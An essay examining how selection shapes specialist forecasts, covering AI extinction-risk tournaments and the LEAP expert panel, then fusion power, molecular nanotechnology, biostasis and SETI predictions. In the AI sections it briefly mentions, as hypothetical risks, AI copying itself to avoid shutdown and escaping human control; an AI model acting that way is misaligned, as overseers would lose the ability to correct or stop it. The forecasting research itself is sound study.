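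The other participants were superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on one of the institute's later projects.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

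In the tournament's survey of participants, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the same survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. These figures cover all 80 experts, including specialists in climate and nuclear weapons, so the share of AI experts with such ties may differ.

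The organisers' methods may have selected experts who were already worried about AI. An AI researcher who found extinction far-fetched had little reason to spend four months in a tournament about it, and was less likely to see it advertised. Effective altruism also steers people who worry about AI into AI safety work, so some of the experts had probably been selected for concern before the tournament. Attending an effective altruism meetup doesn't prove that an expert was worried before studying AI, since someone can study AI for years, become worried and then look for others who share the worry. Reweighting the experts to match the superforecasters' meetup attendance would show how much of the gap between the two groups is associated with attendance, but not whether the experts' concern came before their expertise.

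Survey answers from the wider AI field count against this reading. AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5%, although few of them worked on AI safety. Their question covered a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, which should raise the answer. Even so, the tournament's experts don't look unusually worried compared with their colleagues.

The other reading is that the superforecasters were the unusual group. They had proved their skill on questions about world affairs that resolved fairly soon, and people who expect little to change have an advantage on such questions. Suppose a tournament covers coups, invasions and other dramatic events, of which 5% happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 5% chance will have an average squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.07 for one who gives each a 20% chance. The first forecaster is more likely to be named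 a superforecaster and may then apply the same caution to a technology with no close precedent, where it could be badly wrong.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's effects this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. Discussion was also thin because the organisers spread participants over 59 questions. Another participant complained of careless answers, including a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born.

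Long timelines explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at only 1% even if AGI or something equally transformative arrived by 2070.

The superforecasters were not indifferent to AI either. Nine percent had attended effective altruism meetups, which is surely far above the public's rate, and they had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think, without contradiction, that extinction was very unlikely and that too few people were working to prevent it.

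### Why neither group moved

Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet neither group changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They note that participants with strong fears of AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

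The pattern of short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Anyone who thinks the danger begins when AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control will expect little harm until then, so modest forecasts for 2030 are consistent with alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgment of other people's views is stronger evidence, because we would expect it of people who mostly discuss AI risk with colleagues who share their fears.

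Perfect Bayesians could also have kept disagreeing after seeing the same evidence, like the believers and doubters in the invented field. But each group also learned the other's opinion, which is evidence if the other group knows something. By keeping its own view, each group in effect judged that the other's opinion carried little information.

The tournament's method of rewarding long-run forecasts couldn't show who was right. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay prizes, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure gave AI extinction a 0.088% chance. But most of the people they had to predict also gave low figures, and someone who shares the typical view can guess it more easily.

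By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. It also reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, and that accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

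In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone and deliberately recruited people who disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute released the results in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published them in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

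The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work on the project | 31 | 80 |
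| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

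The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Persuasion explains little of that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The skeptics' median rose as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but reaching the concerned group's starting estimate would have required a ratio of about 333.

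Lack of effort does not explain the stalemate. Eighty hours is two working weeks, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The skeptics might have produced better objections after years of work, but they had at least heard a serious case for concern from people who believed it.

The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. For a typical pair of opponents who began 22.7 percentage points apart, the institute expected learning the answer to narrow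 the gap by only about 1.2 points.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most intellectual work this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. But the skeptics expected AI to take four more centuries to displace humans as the main force in the world. Several skeptics thought their own low figures were alarmingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

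The two groups based their priors on different views of history. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The groups could not settle in eight weeks which prior applies to AI. They also weighed the same arguments differently, because the concerned participants were more willing to trust reasoning with several theoretical steps.

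This is good evidence that such starting points can survive a long exchange of arguments, but weaker evidence that the concerned experts held their views before they studied AI. Some may have begun as doubters and changed their minds over ten years of work, in which case they would have learned little from 31 more hours. Recruiting people who strongly disagree also produces a stubborn sample, because many have already heard and rejected the opposing case.

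Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks they would mainly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though it acknowledges that they might be deferring to people they respect.

### LEAP and its four kinds of expert

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, the institute instead made lists of people policymakers would likely consult about AI and invited them to answer monthly surveys for at least three years. It pays more for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The table gives the figures Murphy and colleagues report for each list.

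| Category | Whom the institute looked for | People on the list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors and authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8%) |
| Economists | Leading economists, including those who study AI and technology | 773 | 66 (9%) |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3%) |
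| Policy | Research staff at institutions prominent in debates about AI | 881 | 96 (11%) |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and took recommendations from invitees. After it sorted everyone by current job, the panel had 339 experts, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The policy group alone includes staff of both Epoch AI and the AI Now Institute, whose views of the industry differ sharply.

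The first three LEAP surveys do not support the popular view that economists are skeptical about AI and AI company employees are optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of its four expert categories on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Each category had only 68 to 119 experts, who disagreed widely among themselves, so the comparisons could easily have missed moderate differences, but they would probably have revealed very large ones.

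Economists mostly choose their profession for reasons unrelated to AI. If hopeful people were much more likely to become AI engineers, engineers' forecasts should differ visibly from economists'. The two groups gave similar forecasts, which is evidence against strong selection on beliefs about AI progress, at least among the kinds of people on the panel.

But those people had more in common than their job titles suggest. The institute found many of its economists through their papers on AI or their attendance at AI conferences. People in any profession who find AI boring or overhyped are also unlikely to agree to answer monthly questions about it for years. If this filter acted equally on all four categories, it would make them alike without making any of them representative. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for differences in who responded, and their main conclusions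 did not change. But they could adjust only for observable characteristics, and interest in AI is hard to observe in people who never replied.

Members of the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, which could reflect either the experts' enthusiasm or their knowledge. Superforecasters gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of forecasts and predicted less progress in 26%. This agreement is better evidence about selection effects than the agreement among the four expert categories, because superforecasters earned their title by forecasting world affairs, regardless of any interest in AI, though they too had to agree to take part. The early surveys mostly concerned capabilities and adoption, so this agreement is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction, where the 2022 groups were furthest apart.

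### When the panel expects AGI

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members whether and when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of such agreement before 2100 as 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

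Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply an even chance overall by the late 2050s, later than 2050 because one fifth of the probability falls on its not happening this century. AI authors in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gave 2042, although that survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence also covers physical tasks and should be harder to meet. The harder goal may have the earlier date because the surveys asked different questions, or because people who write AI papers are more hopeful than a panel that includes economists and policy researchers.

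Asking when the panel will agree also makes the forecast depend on who is on the panel. A panel full of people who are slow to concede that AGI has arrived should give a later date than other panels that expect the same technology. The Forecasting Research Institute misread the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

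LEAP's main advantage over earlier surveys is that it can follow the same people over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help distinguish changes of mind from noise. In the first survey and again nine months later, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New members cannot explain these increases, but the averages exclude people who had stopped answering.

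By spring 2026 superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts on some measures. They gave even odds that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts gave even odds by 2030. In 2022 superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed, while domain experts gave 9%. The questions and many of the participants differed between 2022 and 2026, but if a habit of expecting little change kept superforecasters' estimates low in 2022, it did not stop them from revising their views of AI progress faster than the experts did.

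## Specialist forecasts of fusion power and molecular nanotechnology

The AI panelists will learn by 2030 whether many of their forecasts were right, whereas specialists in fusion power and molecular nanotechnology have often made forecasts that nobody could check until the specialists had retired. Both fields attracted people who expected to transform the world, and both missed their early target dates. Fusion researchers kept their original goal but often received less money than they asked for. Nanotechnology received a great deal of money, but nearly all of it went to work on other goals.

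### Fusion dates since 1955

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse far more readily than other fuels. The fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than was used to heat it. The most developed fusion machine is the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber where magnetic fields keep the fuel away from the walls.

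In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Bhabha ran India's nuclear programme but was not a fusion specialist, so optimism at the time was not limited to people who had chosen fusion as a career. Most later forecasts came from inside the field. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes the table's forecasts from 1989 onwards.

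| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Controlled fusion energy within two decades | Missed |
| 1976 | US government fusion planners | A demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, or never, depending on the budget | No plant, and less money than any of the dates required |
| 1989 | US committee led by John Holdren | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | Consistent so far |
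| 2005 | Garry McCracken and Peter Stott | Electricity on the grid within 30 years | Due by 2035 |
| 2012 | McCracken and Stott, second edition | Electricity on the grid within 30 years | Due by 2042 |
| 2012 | European fusion laboratories | Fusion electricity by 2050 | By 2019 they expected their demonstration plant to start in the 2050s |

Fusion researchers have long heard the joke that their reactor is 30 years away and always will be. McCracken and Stott gave the same 30-year estimate in editions published seven years apart. Turchi, who has spent 60 years around the field, offers a variant in *Fusion power's future* (2022), in which the predicted wait always equals the time since research began in the 1950s, so it grows by a year every year.

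### The review of published estimates

Takeda and colleagues tested the joke by collecting 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was. They fitted separate curves to the figures for a first plant that supplies the grid and for commercial plants. The next table gives the expected wait for a first plant, and its last column adds that wait to the year of writing.

| Approximate year of writing | Expected wait | Implied date |
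|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating. The figures also contradict Turchi's version, which would have put the wait at about 40 years in the early 1990s. But the implied date moved back by 19 years in the first decade and by another 10 in the second, and stayed the same only in the last. A straight line through all the estimates gives a wait that shrank by 2.5 years per decade, when it would have shrunk by ten if the forecasts had been right. Even the 2.5 years could easily be chance, though the curve, which rises and then falls, fits the data significantly better than no trend.

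The underlying data are rough. About a dozen of the 45 publications repeat the joke or play on it, and Takeda and colleagues counted each as a forecast, reasoning that authors choose quotations that match their own expectations. They recorded a 50-year forecast for a book that Francis Chen wrote partly to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The commercial estimates peak at a wait of 53 years in 2001. Of the four commercial estimates the review lists between 1996 and 2003, three come from papers led by Gerald Kulcinski and the fourth is a version of the joke.

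Changes in who was making forecasts also affected the trend. Several of the shortest forecast waits, from 2021 and 2022, are private companies' targets, and such companies hardly figured in the discussion twenty years earlier. Part of the recent optimism therefore comes from new forecasters, and we can't tell from the review how many earlier forecasters changed their minds. Takeda is chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*. He and his colleagues printed every quotation, so readers can find these problems themselves.

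### Company targets and the leading machines

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, surveyed 56 private companies for its July 2026 report, and 71% expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The share was 88% in the 2023 survey, according to a 2024 presentation by the association, and 84% in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. If the questions were comparable, confidence has fallen since 2023 while investment has risen to a record. Physics World describes confidence as growing because it compares the 2026 share with that of 2021, when just over two thirds of companies named the 2030s.

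Turnover among companies could explain some of the fall. Sustainability Online's *Global fusion industry saw record investment last year* (2026) reports that six companies joined the survey that year and three left the market. If all three that left had expected fusion by the 2030s and none of the six newcomers did, the share would have dropped from 84% to about 74% without any company changing its forecast. That is an extreme case, but the survey covers so few companies that a handful of newcomers can noticeably shift the share.

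These companies are also very strongly selected for expecting fusion early. A founder who expected commercial fusion in 2060 would struggle to find investors, so the company would probably not exist. In the 2026 survey, 67% of companies named funding as their main short-term challenge, which gives them a further reason to state early dates.

Several leading projects have already fallen behind schedule. When the members of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in 2016. Its 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which raised $863 million in August 2025, first hoped to run its SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts in 2025 and later moved the date to 2027. General Fusion planned in 2021 to have a demonstration machine running in Britain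 by 2025, and now expects to complete a different programme in 2028. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028 and began work on the plant in 2025.

Holdren, whose committee made the cautious 1989 forecast, is still cautious. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026), he disputes that commercial fusion could be 10 to 20 years away.

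### Missing money or misplaced hope

Fusion researchers often blame the missed dates on a lack of funding. The American planners of 1976 have a strong case for this, because they said in advance that their dates depended on funding. They considered several budgets, projected a demonstration plant in 1990 under the most generous and in 2005 under a modest one, and warned that if spending was too low there would never be a plant. A 1980 law set the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000, but Congress did not then provide the money. By 1995, the President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology was recommending a strategy based on what it thought the government would keep funding.

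Bhabha attached no such condition to his date. Some projects that did get their money were also late. The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, cost about $3.5 billion. Its scientists planned that by 2012 they would get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, but they didn't succeed until December 2022. ITER's members have spent far more than they planned and are still nearly two decades behind. Lack of money therefore explains the absence of a demonstration plant in 2000 better than it explains the delays to particular machines.

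Those delays fit well with Van den Steen's result that people tend to overrate the projects they choose. A plasma physicist who reviewed a book on fusion for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* warned readers that he was likely to overemphasize the subject's importance. But people can choose fusion without expecting it soon. A former leader of MIT's national fusion experiment wrote in a letter to Inference, a science review, that for nearly 30 years the answer to when fusion would arrive had been "not on the grid in my lifetime", and thought that answer was safe if ITER was the only option.

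### Lawrence Lidsky's trouble with fusion

Lawrence Lidsky had about as large a professional stake in fusion as anyone. He wrote his MIT doctoral thesis on plasma in 1962, became associate director of MIT's Plasma Fusion Center in 1978, and was the founding editor of the *Journal of Fusion Energy*, where Takeda and colleagues later published their review. In October 1983 he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in MIT's *Technology Review*.

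Lidsky (1983) accepted that physicists might well get a deuterium-tritium reactor to work, and said this would be a scientific triumph. He objected to the neutrons, which carry 80% of the energy the reaction releases. They have no electric charge, so magnetic fields can't hold them, and they fly into the reactor's walls, weakening the metal and making it radioactive. He argued that the reactor would need thick shielding and frequent repairs, and would be large, complicated, expensive and unreliable. "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it," he wrote. He hoped instead for fuels that produce no neutrons, but admitted that nobody knew how to ignite them and almost nobody was trying.

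Lidsky said he went public because he couldn't start a discussion among his colleagues, some of whom "didn't want to know". He resigned from the center soon afterwards, and Congress cut the fusion budget by 5% the next year, according to MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research*. He later promoted a safer design of fission reactor.

The fullest technical reply came sixteen years later, in Stacey's (1999) *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*. Stacey, a fusion researcher at Georgia Tech, argued that better confinement of the fuel would allow a smaller machine than Lidsky had assumed, with the plasma and its surrounding components 3 to 4 metres in radius instead of 5. New steels and vanadium alloys also looked likely to withstand the neutrons for longer. But Stacey projected that fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from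 advanced fission in the middle of this century. He thereby conceded a good part of Lidsky's point, since a power company has little reason to pay more for a more complicated machine, although he noted that carbon taxes or credits for lighter nuclear waste could change the comparison.

Stacey also wrote that "no one familiar with the subject" considered the neutron damage insurmountable. Lidsky, who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, had called the problems of deuterium and tritium "probably insurmountable". His departure from the field made it easier to describe the remaining specialists as unanimous.

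Stacey observed that officials and other influential outsiders were much more pessimistic about fusion than most of its researchers. He attributed this to a small and persistent group of critics. It may also be because the researchers were the people who had remained hopeful. His evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

Other insiders also criticised the programme after leaving it. In 1997, Robert Hirsch, who had directed the US fusion programme in the 1970s, and two colleagues called the tokamak a dead end in *Fusion Research with a Future* (Issues in Science and Technology). Daniel Jassby, who worked on fusion at Princeton for 25 years, wrote in *Fusion reactors* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017) that he began to look at it "more dispassionately" in retirement. He concluded that a fusion reactor would be in some ways close to the opposite of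 the perfect energy source. These cases suggest that opinions within a field can look more uniform than they are because doubters wait until speaking is less risky for them, though they don't show how many doubters there were.

The programme may also have lacked experienced design engineers and cost estimators, who had played no significant part in it according to a critic who wrote to Physics Today in March 1997. Defenders replied in Physics Today two months later that outside reviewers had repeatedly commended the research. Both could be right, because reviewers can praise the physics without assessing what the electricity would cost.

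Feedback on the physics came quickly. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from true thermonuclear fusion. Further measurements showed that they did not, and the laboratory withdrew the claim in May. Feedback on forecast dates took twenty or thirty years, and each large machine that might have shortened the wait took a decade or more to build. Lidsky's claim that no one will want the reactor has had no direct test in 43 years, because nobody has built one.

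### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, described a machine called an *assembler*. It would be about the size of a large molecule, and would hold reactive molecules and press them into chosen positions so that they bond there. With the right instructions, a set of assemblers could build almost any stable structure atom by atom, including more assemblers. Drexler calculated that if assemblers could copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. This field is now called *molecular nanotechnology*, to distinguish it from other work on very small things.

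Drexler's main evidence came from living cells. Their ribosomes are molecular machines that follow instructions in RNA to link amino acids one by one into proteins. He had proposed in 1981 that engineers could learn to design new proteins, use them to build simple machines, and use those to build stiffer and more versatile ones. Nothing in this plan contradicts known physics, but he described the later steps in much less detail than the first.

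At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Drexler said that fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications of molecular nanotechnology, which would have meant 2007. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which two of his admirers founded in 2002, thought molecular manufacturing might be possible by 2010, was likely by 2015 and was almost certain by 2020. Nobody has built an assembler, but researchers have achieved the first step, designing new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so by computer.

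The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need to control every atom near the site of a reaction, and that there isn't room for so many "fingers". He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

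*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley criticized, and that enzymes and ribosomes don't need them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out making things like steel or silicon crystals, and that pushing two molecules together rarely produces the desired reaction. Drexler said his machines would work without water and pointed to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

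Neither man could cite an experiment that settled the question. That same year a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another back, by mechanical force alone. This showed that one reaction of the kind Drexler needed was possible, but left open whether a machine could perform thousands of different ones reliably. Both men also had a stake in the answer. Drexler had built his career on assemblers, and Smalley had campaigned for a federal nanotechnology programme that stories about runaway robots could have harmed.

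### How the name changed hands

President Clinton announced that programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000, and within five years it was spending more than $1 billion a year. It defined nanotechnology as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition covers much of modern chemistry and materials science, including carbon nanotubes, drug delivery, coatings and computer chips. Chemists and physicists who had no interest in assemblers could apply for the money, and thousands did. Most called their work "nanotechnology", while people who wanted assemblers had to add "molecular".

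When Congress put the programme into law in 2003, it asked the National Academies to study whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, was feasible for manufacturing. Self-assembly is a less contested idea than Drexler's, but the resulting review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), considered his proposals too. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of the systems he proposed, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. No large government programme to build assemblers followed.

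The effect on forecasts had no parallel in fusion, because a chemist who thought assemblers were impossible could have a successful career in nanotechnology without writing about them. People who kept forecasting assemblers were mostly associated with the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, or with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked out detailed designs. A poll of nanotechnologists in 2006 and a poll of people who published on assemblers would probably have had opposite results. The nanotechnologists had better credentials in chemistry, but most had never examined Drexler's calculations, so their lack of interest is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

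Feedback on the forecasts of molecular nanotechnology was slow and limited. The predicted dates passed between 2007 and 2020. In 1996 the Foresight Institute set an intermediate test by offering a $250,000 prize for a working robot arm and a tiny adding device at the nanometre scale, but nobody has won it. Few laboratories worked on the reactions an assembler would need, so the forecasters received little evidence either way. Believers can reasonably say that nobody paid for the research. Fusion researchers make the same argument, but they can show decades of measured improvement in their machines.

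### A survey of biostasis practitioners

*Biostasis* means preserving people after legal death, usually at very low temperatures, in the hope that future technology can revive them. That hope depends on forecasts like Drexler's. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 researchers, clinicians and others who work in the field to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025. They recruited speakers from a biostasis conference and people they knew through their own contacts, and 22 of those invited responded.

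Respondents to the questionnaire estimated the probability that each of three methods would ever be technically able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier, assuming that civilisation and the organisations storing the bodies survived. The mean estimate was 53% for molecular nanotechnology, which would take the preserved brain apart and rebuild it molecule by molecule. It was 62% for whole brain emulation and 23% for repairing cells in place with tiny robots. Only five respondents rated their own knowledge of molecular nanotechnology as high.

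McKenzie and colleagues say that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists, because they chose the field and some have money or careers at stake. Several of the team work for, or own shares in, organisations that preserve people. This openness is unusual, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, because nobody asked cryobiologists or chemists outside the field the same questions.

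The low figure for cell repair is compatible with strong selection, because a person can join the field after finding one method promising and still be sceptical about the others. Selection on prior belief would raise people's estimates of the chance of revival by at least one method more than their estimates for any single method.

The same people were more cautious about freezing a living person and reviving them in good health, which researchers could demonstrate without nanotechnology. Of those who answered, 70% were less than 90% confident that anyone would publish such a result before 2100. Experiments can correct their views within a few years, and researchers have already frozen and revived nematode worms, though no whole mammal. The 53% for nanotechnology will stay untested until someone tries to revive a preserved patient.

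## Specialist forecasts in SETI and space settlement

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for radio or light signals from other civilisations. Like fusion specialists, SETI specialists have predicted when they would succeed and been wrong. They have found nothing in more than 65 years (Taipei Times, 2026), though they would have expected mostly silence even if the galaxy held thousands of civilisations. Advocates of space settlement have also missed their predicted dates. In both fields, people can be sure that something is possible without agreeing that it is near.

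### The Green Bank meeting

In 1960 Frank Drake, a young astronomer at the observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars for about 150 hours. He picked up one false alarm, from a source on Earth. J. P. T. Pearman of the National Academy of Sciences then asked him to help arrange a small meeting to judge whether such a search had a reasonable chance of success. The meeting opened on 1 November 1961.

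Besides these two, daviddarling.info's *Green Bank Observatory* lists eight people: the observatory's director, Otto Struve; the physicist Philip Morrison; the astronomers Carl Sagan and Su-Shu Huang; the chemist Melvin Calvin; Bernard Oliver of Hewlett-Packard; the businessman and radio amateur Dana Atchley; and John Lilly, who studied dolphins. Morrison had co-written the 1959 paper that proposed such searches. Lilly told the others that he heard signs of language in his recordings of dolphins, and by the end of the meeting they were calling themselves the Order of the Dolphin. Discover's *Drake's Brave Guess* describes the meeting as their first chance to discuss "a subject that had fascinated them".

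To give the meeting an agenda, Drake wrote on a blackboard the factors that determine *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 | About 1 to 3 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | Close to 1 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 | Perhaps 0.4, counting Earth-sized planets at the right temperature |
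| fl | Share of those on which life begins | 1 | None beyond Earth |
| fi | Share of those on which intelligence evolves | 1 | None beyond Earth |
| fc | Share of those that can and do send signals | 0.1 to 0.2 | None beyond Earth |
| L | Years for which a civilisation sends signals | 1,000 to 100 million | None beyond Earth |

Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 20 civilisations, and multiplying the highest gives 50 million. Accounts of the meeting differ on the guesses for some factors. According to the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, the participants thought nearly all stars had planets.

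The two guesses of 1, that life always begins where it can and that it always becomes intelligent, look most like the work of a selected group. If each factor were 1 in 100 instead, the answer would be 10,000 times smaller. The participants included no evolutionary biologist, and evolutionary biologists later became some of the best-known doubters. George Gaylord Simpson remarked in 1964 that those studying life beyond Earth had yet to show that it existed. Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of the billions of species on Earth had become intelligent in this sense.

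*The 1961 conference where brilliant scientists came together* (Billings, 2013) describes how the participants still disagreed widely about L. Morrison had worked on the atomic bomb and feared that civilisations destroy themselves soon after they learn to send signals. If they lasted only a decade, there would probably be just one in the galaxy at any time. Sagan thought some might last for billions of years. Drake guessed 10,000 years, which implied about 10,000 civilisations, so astronomers would have to examine some 10 million stars to find one. Billings suspects it was no coincidence that this estimate made success difficult but possible. Drake had just spent two months searching, so he had reason to avoid an estimate that made the search hopeless.

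The enthusiasts were probably too cautious, rather than too hopeful, about the share of stars with planets, the best-tested of their uncertain guesses.

### Seth Shostak's coffee

Drake expected the search to take decades or even centuries. Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, predicted a detection within about two decades in a 2004 paper for *Acta Astronautica*.

Shostak explains his method in *Alien life is not so far away*. He started from estimates of how many civilisations exist, which put the nearest one between 200 and 1,000 light-years away. He then asked how long telescopes would need to examine all the likely stars within that distance. Search speed depends mostly on computers, and he assumed it would double every 18 months, as computing power per dollar had been doing. Over 24 years that makes 16 doublings, so searches would become about 65,000 times faster.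 If speed doubled every two years, the rate he gave in 2020, they would become only about 4,000 times faster.

Under this model, half of all the stars ever examined are examined in the last 18 months. Someone who believes it should expect to hear nothing for most of the period, so silence gives them no reason to revise the forecast until the deadline is close.

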